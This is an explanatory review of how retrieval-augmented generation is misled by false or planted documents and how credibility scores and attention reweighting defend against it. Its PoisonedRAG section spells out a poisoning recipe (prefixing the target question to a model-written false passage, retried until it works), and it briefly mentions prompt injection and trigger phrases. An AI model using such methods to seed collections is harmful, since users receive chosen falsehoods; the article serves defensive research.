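# Defending retrieval-augmented generation against misinformation by adjusting attention to source credibility

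## How retrieved documents shape an answer, and how false ones mislead it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input, so that the model can draw on them as it writes an answer. Search chatbots and tools for medicine, finance and law use RAG because a model's own knowledge stops at the date of its training data and because models sometimes invent facts. However, a false document in the input can lead the model to a false answer. One family of defences gives each document a credibility score, which estimates how likely it is to be free of misinformation, and reduces the influence of documents with low scores. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known version, credibility-aware attention modification (*CrAM*), which makes this adjustment inside the model while it runs.

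### From question to answer

A RAG system consists of a collection of documents, a retriever that searches it, and a language model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) divide the system's work into two steps, retrieval and generation.

The retriever relies on an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects receive similar embeddings. When a question arrives, the system encodes it, measures how close its embedding lies to that of every document in the collection, and keeps the closest few. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this as

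R(q, D) = Top-k { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) }

where q is the question, D the collection, E the encoder, σ a measure of similarity such as the dot product, and k the number of documents to keep. Zou and colleagues set k to five. The system then joins the documents to the question, adds an instruction, and passes the whole text to the language model, which writes the answer.

This formula does not measure whether a passage is true. A passage stating that Tim Cook runs OpenAI is about as close to the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as a passage naming Sam Altman. Older retrievers that compare words instead of embeddings have the same limitation. Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, tested one retriever of each type and found that both readily fetched fabricated passages, since they select passages that match the question and cannot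 tell whether those passages are authentic.

### How a document influences the next word

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. It represents each token as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, the attention mechanism lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. The layer computes three new vectors for every token: a query, which it uses to search the other tokens; a key, against which it compares queries; and a value, which holds the content to pass on. The attention weights are

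A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

Here Q and K hold all the queries and keys, one per row, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ gives a matching score for each pair of tokens, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so each row of A contains positive weights that sum to one. Multiplying A by the values V gives each token a blend of the others' content. Models that write from left to right also mask later tokens, giving them a weight of zero.

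Suppose that the input holds two documents naming Altman and one naming Cook, and that the model has so far written "The CEO of OpenAI is". The row of weights for the token "is", cut down to four tokens and with invented scores, might look like this:

| Token | Score | e to the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI" in the question | 1 | 2.72 | 0.07 |
| "Altman" in document 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.20 |
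| "Altman" in document 2 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.20 |
| "Cook" in document 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.53 |

The false document scores one point more than each true one, so the exponential gives it 2.7 times the weight of each. More than half of the blend now comes from "Cook", which makes his name more likely to come next. The two true documents together get only about 0.4 of the weight, so true documents can be in the majority and still not get most of the attention.

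This row belongs to a single attention head. Each layer has many heads, which compute their own queries, keys and weights in parallel. Llama3-8B, a small open model used in several of the experiments below, has 32 layers of 32 heads. Heads differ in what they do, and later layers transform the output of earlier ones, so a large weight in one head does not determine the answer. But a programmer can change the weights during a run, and since each row sums to one, lowering the weight on a doubtful document raises the weight on the rest of the input.

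### Error, poor sources and poisoning

A false document, meaning one that supports a wrong answer, can enter a collection without anyone intending harm. Writers make mistakes, and people now publish text containing facts that a language model invented. A page that was right when its author wrote it may be wrong by the time a retriever finds it. Pages from sources with weak editorial standards, such as partisan sites and anonymous blogs, are more likely to contain errors.

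In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately plants documents to obtain a chosen wrong answer, for instance by editing Wikipedia, running a fake news site or, as an insider, adding files to a company's archive. In practice, poisoning can be hard to distinguish from carelessness. Lawfare distinguishes direct attempts to corrupt AI systems from cases in which a propaganda story has passed through so many outlets that search engines pick it up anyway. A reputable collection offers only partial protection. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documented Wikipedia contributors citing a network of pro-Kremlin sites as sources, which gave the network's claims a route into one of the collections RAG systems most often use.

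Researchers usually assume the attacker has limited powers. In their survey, Tran and colleagues consider it realistic to assume insert-only access to the collection, meaning the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. Assumptions about the retriever and the language model vary. A "white-box" attacker knows a component's internal parameters, which is plausible when the operator has used a public model, while a "black-box" attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. In their black-box setting, Zou and colleagues assume the attacker cannot even query the retriever or the language model.

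The number of planted documents matters too. Zou and colleagues allow five for each question. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) cuts this to one, on the grounds that a single text is easier to plant and harder to notice. It reports better results than earlier attacks.

Planted documents can also contain instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection, or take effect only when a question contains a trigger phrase. A document that contains only a false claim is harder to tell from an ordinary page.

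### Measuring the damage

Most experiments use questions with short factual answers, which a program can mark. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer after normalisation, which typically means ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "Sam Altman", even the correct answer "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" scores zero.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. In the Altman example, the answer has six words after normalisation and two of them match the reference, so P is 1/3, R is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Security papers also use F1 to measure how many planted documents the retriever fetched.

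Evaluating a defence requires measuring accuracy both with and without false documents in the input, because a defence that helps when they are present can reduce accuracy when they are absent. For example, a system that ignored every document would be immune to poisoning but would lose the benefit of retrieval.

Attack success rate is the percentage of questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. A system can also refuse to answer or make an unrelated mistake, so attack success rate and accuracy need not add up to 100%. Zou and colleagues count a success whenever the chosen answer appears anywhere in the output. They checked this rule by reading the outputs themselves. For GPT-4 under their black-box attack, the automatic count was 97% and the human count was 92%.

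### What the early experiments found

Pan and colleagues named the problem misinformation pollution. They took 1,500 questions answerable from Wikipedia and 1,534 about COVID-19 news, and had GPT-3.5 write a fake document for each. In one condition, the model wrote a background article, and any falsehood in it came from the model. In the other three, the researchers supplied a wrong answer, and the model wrote an article supporting it, altered a genuine article to fit it, or restated it in ten ways.

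The fakes made up at most about 0.1% of either collection, yet accuracy fell in nearly every test. On the Wikipedia questions, the best system's exact-match score fell from 49.7 to 47.4 with accidental falsehoods, to about 42 or 43 with fake or altered articles, and to 30.5 with the restatements. In the worst case, GPT-3.5 with a word-matching retriever fell from 28.2 to 3.5. That is a loss of about 25 points, or 87% in relative terms, which is the figure often quoted.

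In this study, the restatements did the most damage even though a human reader would spot them most easily, so text that looks suspicious to people can still mislead a model. Supplying more passages to dilute the fakes helped little or made things worse. Performance generally dropped more on the COVID-19 questions than on the Wikipedia ones. The researchers traced this to a news collection with fewer relevant documents, where a fake has less accurate text to compete with.

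*PoisonedRAG* turned pollution into a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks a question and the false answer the model should give. The attack works only if the retriever fetches the planted text and the language model follows it, so each text had two parts. For the model, GPT-4 wrote a passage of about 30 words supporting the chosen answer. The attacker tested the passage on a model and asked for a new one if it failed; getting a passage that worked took about two attempts on average. For the retriever, the black-box version put the target question in front of the passage, since no text is more similar to the question than the question itself.

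On 100 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with five such texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones. It needed both parts of each text to reach that rate. Texts containing only the question always reached the model but succeeded 3% of the time. Those containing only the passage made up about half of the retrieved texts and succeeded 69% of the time.

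The planted texts filled about 96% of the five retrieved places, so for most questions the model saw little or nothing that contradicted the false claim. A model that answers from unanimous evidence is working as designed. The 97% figure therefore shows how easily an attacker can control what is retrieved, but not what happens when true and false documents are retrieved together, which is the situation a credibility score is meant to resolve.

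Deng and colleagues tested the effect of a false document by placing one beside four passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama3-8B's exact-match score on Natural Questions was 20.6 with no documents, 33.1 with the four Wikipedia passages, and 16.0 when the false document was added. The researchers tested three models on two question sets, and in five of the six combinations the model scored lower with the false document included than with no documents. Because the experiment always gives the model a false document, it measures the harm one causes but not how often a model would receive one.

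### Search assistants in use

Evidence from deployed systems is more limited, and researchers disagree about it. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They attributed 3.6 million articles in 2024 to the network and argued that it targets chatbots more than human readers.

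NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the Pravda network's false claims, wording each as an innocent question, a leading question and a malicious request. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no real response. Repeating a claim does not prove that it came from the network's pages. UNITED24 Media relayed a narrower count of 56 answers, about 12%, that linked directly to Pravda articles.

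In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute NewsGuard's conclusion. In April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to Pravda sites. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. They criticize the NewsGuard report for withholding its full set of prompts, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

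They attribute the references to Pravda to data voids, topics on which reliable pages are scarce. Almost all the references came from narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered. They take this as evidence against "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of the web to influence chatbots, because successful grooming should show up across all kinds of prompts. The researchers who coined the term argue that the seeding is deliberate in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

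The low rates usefully correct the figure of one in three, although they come from only 13 prompts and Gemini supported the false claims in 13.5% of its answers. The inference about grooming is weaker, at least for chatbots that search the web. A retriever that ranks by relevance will surface a planted article mainly when a question closely matches it and few other pages do, so deliberate seeding and a data void would look much the same in the results. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create such voids artificially. For someone building a defence, the motive matters less than this shared mechanism, which the COVID-19 results of Pan and colleagues also suggest.

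Other audits fall between the two. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, investigated how often chatbots surface Russian state media. According to the Odessa Journal's summary, about 18% of answers referred to state or pro-Kremlin outlets, with roughly 25% for manipulative prompts and just over 10% for neutral ones. An answer that refers to these outlets may still be correct. Four Nordic fact-checking organisations, working together as EDMO NORDIS, tested chatbots with twelve prompts in Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian and found that the chatbots repeated Russian propaganda only in some specific cases.

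In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) examined source quality on more ordinary questions than those about state propaganda. They studied a service that explains the European Union to Icelanders, before its relaunch ahead of the August 2026 referendum. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of expert articles and once from the open web. Five experts reviewed the results and objected to at least one cited source in 65 of 187 web-search answers (35%), almost always because they thought it untrustworthy or irrelevant. They objected to archive sources far less often and only for being out of date, but the archive left many questions unanswered.

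The 35% figure shows how much doubtful material open search can bring in even when nobody is attacking. It does not estimate how often the service would mislead people, because an objectionable source may still be accurate. Fluent and relevant answers were no more likely than other answers to rest on sound sources. Einarsson and colleagues also cite a 2026 test in which a journalist put an invented claim on a personal web page and, within a day, found mainstream assistants repeating it as fact.

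### Possible responses

Where models don't discount unreliable sources on their own, developers can intervene at several points. Scoring estimates each document's credibility from its content, its publisher or both. Attention reweighting multiplies the model's attention weights by those scores as it runs, then rescales them to sum to one. Credibility-aware fine-tuning trains the model on examples whose documents carry credibility labels, so that it learns to use them. Removal deletes suspect documents before they reach the model. Isolation has the model answer from each document or small group of documents separately, then combines the answers, which limits any one document's influence on the final answer. Cross-checking compares documents with one another, or with what the model learned in training, to find claims that lack support elsewhere.

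## Whether models discount unreliable sources unaided

A language model needs outside correction only if unreliable documents influence it too much when it sees only their text and source names. Using source names well takes three abilities, which experiments can test separately: recognising the weaker source when asked, pointing out the weakness while answering, and giving that source less influence over the answer. Most models can recognise the weaker source when the contrast is stark, but whether they then give it less influence varies widely between models and tasks.

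Early work on conflicting documents paid little attention to who wrote them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan and colleagues examined the relevance and style of the evidence but not its source, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert noted in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026).

### Source names and repetition

To isolate the effect of a source's name, Schuster and colleagues used facts that no model could know. They invented 373 people, buildings, organisations and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of equally plausible, conflicting records. Each prompt showed two records as tables and asked a multiple-choice question about the detail that differed. The researchers credited the tables to invented government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and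 showed each pair in both orders. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma-3 families.

The measure of source preference is the change in an answer's probability when the sources appear. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 65% when a government agency backs that answer and a social media user backs the other. Its preference for the government source is then 15 percentage points.

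Every model favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and the combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, and 11 kept the same ranking of sources.

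Source names influence these models when nothing else separates two claims, but repetition easily overturns that influence. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media, presented in three ways. When two users each had their own copy of the table, the models' preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points and all 13 favoured social media. When a single table credited both users, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government. When the same user's table appeared twice, with no new user backing the claim, the shift was 30.0 points.

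Repeated text therefore mattered far more than the number of people behind it. This fits what Pan and colleagues found, since their most damaging fakes restated a wrong answer in ten ways. The effect also helps an attacker who plants five texts for each question, as in *PoisonedRAG*. Deleting exact copies would solve the problem in this experiment, but reworded copies are harder to find, and some repetition in a real collection comes from independent sources that agree.

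Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually too little to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers with and without repeated tables, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government source and an unattributed claim, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept about 73% of its original preference for the government source.

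The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared these stated preferences with the models' behaviour in 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types. In 139 of them, the stated preference favoured the same source type as the behaviour but was significantly stronger. In 38, it favoured the other source type. A model's stated preferences are therefore an unreliable guide to how much a source will influence its answers.

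### Recognising a weak source but using it anyway

The tables in that experiment were short and uniform, and the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), whose acronym stands for Synthetic Media Literacy, used longer documents and stronger contrasts between sources. GPT-4o wrote documents in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site, and unattributed conspiratorial writing. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each came with a web address, and the researchers mixed in irrelevant pages to imitate search results.

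The prompts told models to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones, so these models had more help than an ordinary system might give them. There were three tasks:

- **Ignoring a dubious source.** Only one document answers the question, and it comes from 4chan, fan fiction or an unknown author. The model should reply "I don't know".
- **Resolving a contradiction.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
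- **Filtering while summarising.** A reliable and an unreliable document each contain a fact that the other lacks. The model should leave the unreliable document's fact out of its summary, and a second language model checks whether it did.

The table shows error rates averaged over the sources, or pairs of sources, in each task.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
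| Ignoring a dubious source | 99.5% | 51.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Resolving a contradiction | 20.3% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Filtering while summarising | 40.8% | 23.2% | 41.7% | 54.0% |

A model that nearly always chooses Britannica over 4chan will still repeat 4chan when no other document covers the point. This contrast between the first two rows is the most useful result. The summaries show the same weakness, because nothing in the reliable document contradicts the unreliable one's extra fact. In a data void, a model would often have no reliable document that contradicts the unreliable one.

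However, the first task may make models look somewhat worse than they are in practice. Its prompt allowed only an answer or "I don't know", so a model could not give the figure and warn that it came from a fan fiction site. Such a warning would help a reader, and the near-total failure rates don't measure how often models would have given one.

When asked separately, every model could identify the better sources. Ahdritz and Kleiman also found this knowledge in the models' reasoning. In one case, Gemini wrote early in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source and that caution was needed. But its draft then alluded to a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction, and its final summary named the programme.

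The researchers repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site. They inserted a trivial conflicting detail into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate rose to 28.8% and Gemini's to 24.0%, perhaps because two news articles resemble each other more than a newspaper resembles 4chan. Most of Gemini's errors were replies of "I don't know", which it gave 22% of the time and which were counted as errors. It rarely gave the wrong detail. When asked to explain, Gemini usually said that the Reuters article was more trustworthy, but it had not used that judgement to choose between the two.

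The order of the documents also affected some models. Llama 3.3 70B did 7 to 19 points better when the reliable document came first, depending on the pair of sources. GPT-4o did better when it came second, by as much as 22 points. A retriever orders documents by relevance, so this preference can make a model more or less likely to rely on a false document, regardless of who wrote it.

### The effect of authoritative style

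Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether an unreliable source gains influence by sounding rigorous, even when its figures are impossible. Each model read a workplace message thread and then estimated a quantity such as customer retention. In the thread, a senior authority, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party gave estimates of the same quantity. The researchers varied how the analyst presented a figure that differed from the others, and how many of the other sources agreed. They ran more than a million trials on Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think.

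They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the figure from the source under study, here the analyst, and the consensus is the mean of the other sources' figures. If the consensus is 100, the analyst says 200 and the model answers 140, the index is (140 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.4. The model's answer is 40% of the way from the consensus to the analyst's figure. An index of 0 means the answer equals the consensus, and 1 means it equals the analyst's figure.

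In some trials the analyst described a sensible method and gave valid statistics, while in others the analyst described the same method but gave impossible statistics. For example, the analyst estimated retention at 75% from 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size would give an interval of about 1.7 percentage points either side, not 0.03.

When the analyst disagreed with all three others, impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. Opus 4.5 had an index of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones, while GPT-5.4 had 0.48 and 0.58. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did. Technical jargon from the wrong field, however, gave the analyst little more influence than a bare assertion.

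When the researchers showed the models the analyst's message by itself and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. They did worse on a flaw in a marketing study that took specialist knowledge to spot, where the highest detection rate was 23%. The comparison with the message thread is imperfect because only the review prompt asked for criticism. The models also found fault with every valid claim they reviewed.

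The reasoning traces show more directly that a model can question a source and still rely on it. In the retention trials, Opus 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 15% of its traces, but endorsed the analyst anyway in 65% of those. Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29% and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one trace, Sonnet called the interval suspicious, then estimated 52% to 55%. The consensus was about 82% and the analyst's figure was 49%, so the index was between 0.8 and 0.9.

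Asking models to think critically made almost no difference. Asking them to check the statistics, or giving them a checklist of the exact flaws, reduced the influence of impossible figures in several models but also reduced that of valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, which is too harsh a description of some of their results. With the checklist, GPT-5.4's index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible figures and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. But a developer who could write such a checklist would already know the document's flaws.

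The researchers also tested the two open models with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. The probes could usually tell valid statistics from impossible ones when the models read a claim alone, but did little better than chance when the models read the full thread. On this evidence, a defence cannot just amplify a model's internal signal that a document is unreliable, because that signal may be missing when it is most needed. However, the probes could have missed a signal stored in a more complex form.

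### Real news sites

Models also find it harder to judge the reliability of ordinary publishers than that of fan fiction. *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests models on artificial websites, leaves out sites of medium credibility because models in pilot runs struggled to tell them from good and bad ones.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, for a number such as a country's teacher-to-pupil ratio. They then told the model that a named news site, one of 132 real ones, had given another figure, and asked again. The site's figure was a third, half, one, two or three times the true value. A model that uses source quality well should revise its answer more when the site has a higher reliability rating, so the researchers measured the rank correlation between the site's rating and the size of the revision.

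Over nearly 670,000 trials, the models did little better than chance. A site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, although neither had much effect. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at taking the source's quality into account. Simple prompts, such as asking the model to rate the source first, brought some improvement. In a smaller trial, *ConflictScore* (2026) asked gpt-oss-20b to assess its documents' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

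Ashkinaze and colleagues' figures come from tests in which the model sees one claim from one site, with no competing document. A model that adopts whatever number it is given would score near chance even if it could rank the sites perfectly. The dubious-source task has the same problem, though Ashkinaze and colleagues use real publishers.

Deployed search assistants seem more selective. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the pages assistants cited came from higher-ranked domains than the pages they retrieved. However, the ranking it used, Tranco, reflects popularity, and a popular site can still publish false claims.

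### Newer models and longer reasoning

The most recent comparison shows that some frontier models now also discount the sources they recognize as unreliable, at least when the evidence about each source is explicit. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026, *What Counts as Evidence?*) wrote 500 scenarios containing conflicting reports and tested 13 models. In one part, two observers disagree, and the prompt states how often each observer's earlier reports proved correct. The researchers then swap only the two records. A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record reverses its choice every time, for a change of 100 points.

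| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All six models could tell which observer had the better record, but their use of that knowledge ranged from none to complete. The conflicts had no single correct answer, and a model that made little use of the record did not necessarily ignore all the evidence. GPT-5.4's choices changed by 70 points when the researchers varied whether the reports came from independent evidence, but it evidently gave little weight to past accuracy, the kind of information that a credibility score summarises.

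Newer versions did not improve steadily. The three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.8, changed by 0.7, 4.0 and 0.0 points. Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that laid out the facts in a structured record. Adding a principle for weighing those facts made the two 27-billion-parameter models in that trial 39 and 47 points more sensitive to past accuracy than the record alone did. A smaller model showed no comparable gain. The larger models could use the information when the prompt explained how, and a system might give similar help by putting credibility scores in the prompt.

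Size alone helped little in the SMeL Test. Llama 3.3 70B was no better than Llama 3.1 8B at resolving contradictions, and Gemma 3 27B clearly beat the 4B version only when the contradictions involved unattributed documents. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on contradictions. The benefit was less dependable in summaries, where o3, a reasoning model, included the unreliable fact more often than GPT-4o for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources.

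Step-by-step reasoning can even make models easier to mislead. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly every time and added misleading context from sources ranging from friends to academic papers. Accuracy fell further when the source was more authoritative, so relying on source names is risky when an attacker can forge them. On the facts that Qwen3-30B knew most securely, accuracy fell by 14.6 points when it answered directly and by 33.9 points when the prompt asked it to reason first. Asking it to reconsider its answer in a second turn limited the loss to 9.8 points. Reconsidering also helped in nearly all the other conditions, including for a version of Qwen3 trained to reason.

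These differences matter for attention reweighting because it requires access to a model's internals, so outside developers cannot add it to a closed model. It is easiest to use on small open models, which are also among those where it is most needed. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, swapping the observers' records changed the choices of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than 9 points. For a model like GPT-6 Sol, stating each source's record plainly in the prompt may be enough.

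## Giving each document a credibility score

A system needs credibility scores before it can put them in a prompt or use them to change a model's attention. Deng and colleagues assume that other tools can supply good scores. Their main experiment used ideal scores, assigned by an experimenter who knows which documents are false. Each Wikipedia passage got a 10 and each fabricated document got a 1. A deployed system needs estimated scores, which a model or a rule produces without knowing which documents are false. The estimate can draw on the document's text, age and publisher, its agreement with other documents, or its publisher's record.

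### Asking a model to rate the text

For their estimated scores, Deng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate each document's authenticity from 0 to 10, using its own knowledge. The prompt included two worked examples. One was a passage claiming that Einstein won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, with a score of 0 and an explanation that Röntgen won it in 1901. The other was an accurate passage about Röntgen, with a score of 10.

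The researchers evaluated these scores with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of true documents that score above it against the share of false ones that do. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random true document scores higher than a random false one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two true documents score 9 and 6 and two false ones score 7 and 2, the true document scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

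GPT-3.5's scores had an AUC of 0.801, so a random true document would score higher than a random false one about 80% of the time. But in most of the CrAM experiments, a false document appears with four true ones and must score below all four to rank last. If the true documents' scores vary independently and there are no ties, the chance of that is between 41% (0.801⁴) and 80%. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not show that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of being free of misinformation.

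This test may have been easier than real use because the true and false documents differed in style. The true ones were Wikipedia passages, and the false ones were short pieces that GPT-3.5 had written to look like CNN news, so a rater could tell them apart partly by how they sounded. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that error rates rose when they moved from stark contrasts between sources to pairs of real news articles.

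A rater that relies on its own knowledge is weakest on facts newer than its training data. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, object that this defeats the purpose of RAG, which is to supply what the model does not know. The rater may even score an outdated page higher than an accurate new one. For example, if a company has changed its chief executive since the rater was trained, only the outdated page matches what the rater learned.

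Giving the rater access to current news can help. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, scored posts on X by combining readers' fact-checks with a verdict from GPT-4o, which was given ten retrieved news articles. They tested the verdicts on 1,165 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had already assessed. For claims made in 2024, GPT-4o did better with the articles than without them, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with articles did as well as GPT-4o without them. However, the news archive only went back to January 2024, so for the 76% of claims that were older, the search returned recent articles on similar subjects, which made the verdicts worse. The best version retrieved articles only for claims from 2024 and had an F1 of 79%, calculated here from correct labels instead of matching words.

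In the combined score, GPT-4o's verdict counts as ten votes and each reader's rating of a fact-check counts as one. If GPT-4o rates a post as misleading but 200 of 240 readers' votes support it, the post's score is 200 / 250 = 0.8. With no readers' votes, the score would be 0. Few documents in a RAG collection come with readers' fact-checks, so the score would usually depend only on GPT-4o's verdict. The rater also needs trustworthy news articles, but identifying trustworthy sources is the problem the scores were supposed to solve.

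Rating documents one at a time has an advantage, because the models that Pradhan and Goley tested were much better at catching impossible statistics in a separate review than in a longer thread. But the models also criticised valid claims in those reviews, so a rater may give accurate documents low scores.

### Combining relevance, age and source

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, a different team from the one that named misinformation pollution, calculate credibility from facts about the document. They developed credibility-aware generation (CAG), which trains a model to use credibility labels, and produced the labels for their tests with this rule:

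Cred = min(max(R − floor(T / threshold), 1), S)

R is the document's relevance according to the retriever, scored 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low. T is the time between the document's publication and the question. Floor rounds down to a whole number. S is the reliability of the source, scored on the same scale as R.

For example, a highly relevant article from a reliable newspaper might be 45 days old when the user asks the question, with a threshold of 30 days. Since floor(45 / 30) is 1, the article's age reduces R from 3 to 2. The source level is 3, so the final score is min(2, 3) = 2, or medium credibility. The same article from a level 1 source would score 1.

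A language model chooses the threshold by estimating how long news about the question stays current. It picks from five options between one week and six months, and the system takes a vote over three attempts. This choice can move the newspaper article from one end of the scale to the other:

| Threshold | Levels lost through age | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3 | 1 (low) |
| One month | 1 | 2 (medium) |
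| Three months | 0 | 3 (high) |

The age term helps with pages that were accurate when published but are now out of date. One test question asks about a recent recall of more than 30,000 pounds of a food product. Among the documents, reports from 2019 about beef and chicken recalls get low credibility labels, while reports from November 2023 about Tyson's chicken nuggets get high ones. Scoring the reports on accuracy alone would not favor the newer ones.

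However, only S protects against deliberate falsehoods, because an attacker can make a planted article as relevant and recent as necessary. The rule does not include a method for estimating S. In the test with fake news, Pan and colleagues set S themselves, marking articles from established news sites as reliable and articles written by a language model as unreliable. Those were ideal scores, so the test does not measure how well a system would identify unreliable sources by itself.

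For ordinary questions, the researchers based the labels on relevance alone, and better labels would have helped considerably. They compared these labels with "golden" ones, which rate the passages that support the correct answer as highly credible and all others as low. Golden labels raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter CAG model by an average of 14.4 points on three question sets. On MuSiQue, where each question requires facts from several documents, accuracy rose from 34.0% to 62.6%. But the other passages in MuSiQue are mostly distractions, not false documents, so this gain reflects better identification of useful passages.

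Models that had not been trained to use credibility labels usually did worse with a finer scale. Accuracy fell in 12 of 16 pairings of model and question set when the prompt gave scores from 0 to 9 instead of three levels. This result may not apply to attention reweighting, which uses the scores as numbers in a calculation, whereas these models had to interpret them as text.

### Measuring agreement among documents

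Retrieved documents often disagree. *ConflictScore* cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions turn up contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses these differences to estimate credibility, assuming that credible documents resemble one another. The method requires no knowledge of the facts or the publishers, so it can work on subjects that are too new for a rater to judge.

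CrEst assumes that the retrieved documents are scattered around an unseen "true" document. Let λᵢ be the embedding of document i and λ* the embedding of the true document. The document's error is its expected squared distance from the truth, and its credibility score is the inverse of that error:

eᵢ = E‖λᵢ − λ*‖²

sᵢ = 1 / eᵢ

Measuring eᵢ directly is impossible because λ* is unknown. CrEst instead relates eᵢ to dᵢⱼ, the measurable squared distance between retrieved documents i and j, through the equation dᵢⱼ = eᵢ + eⱼ.

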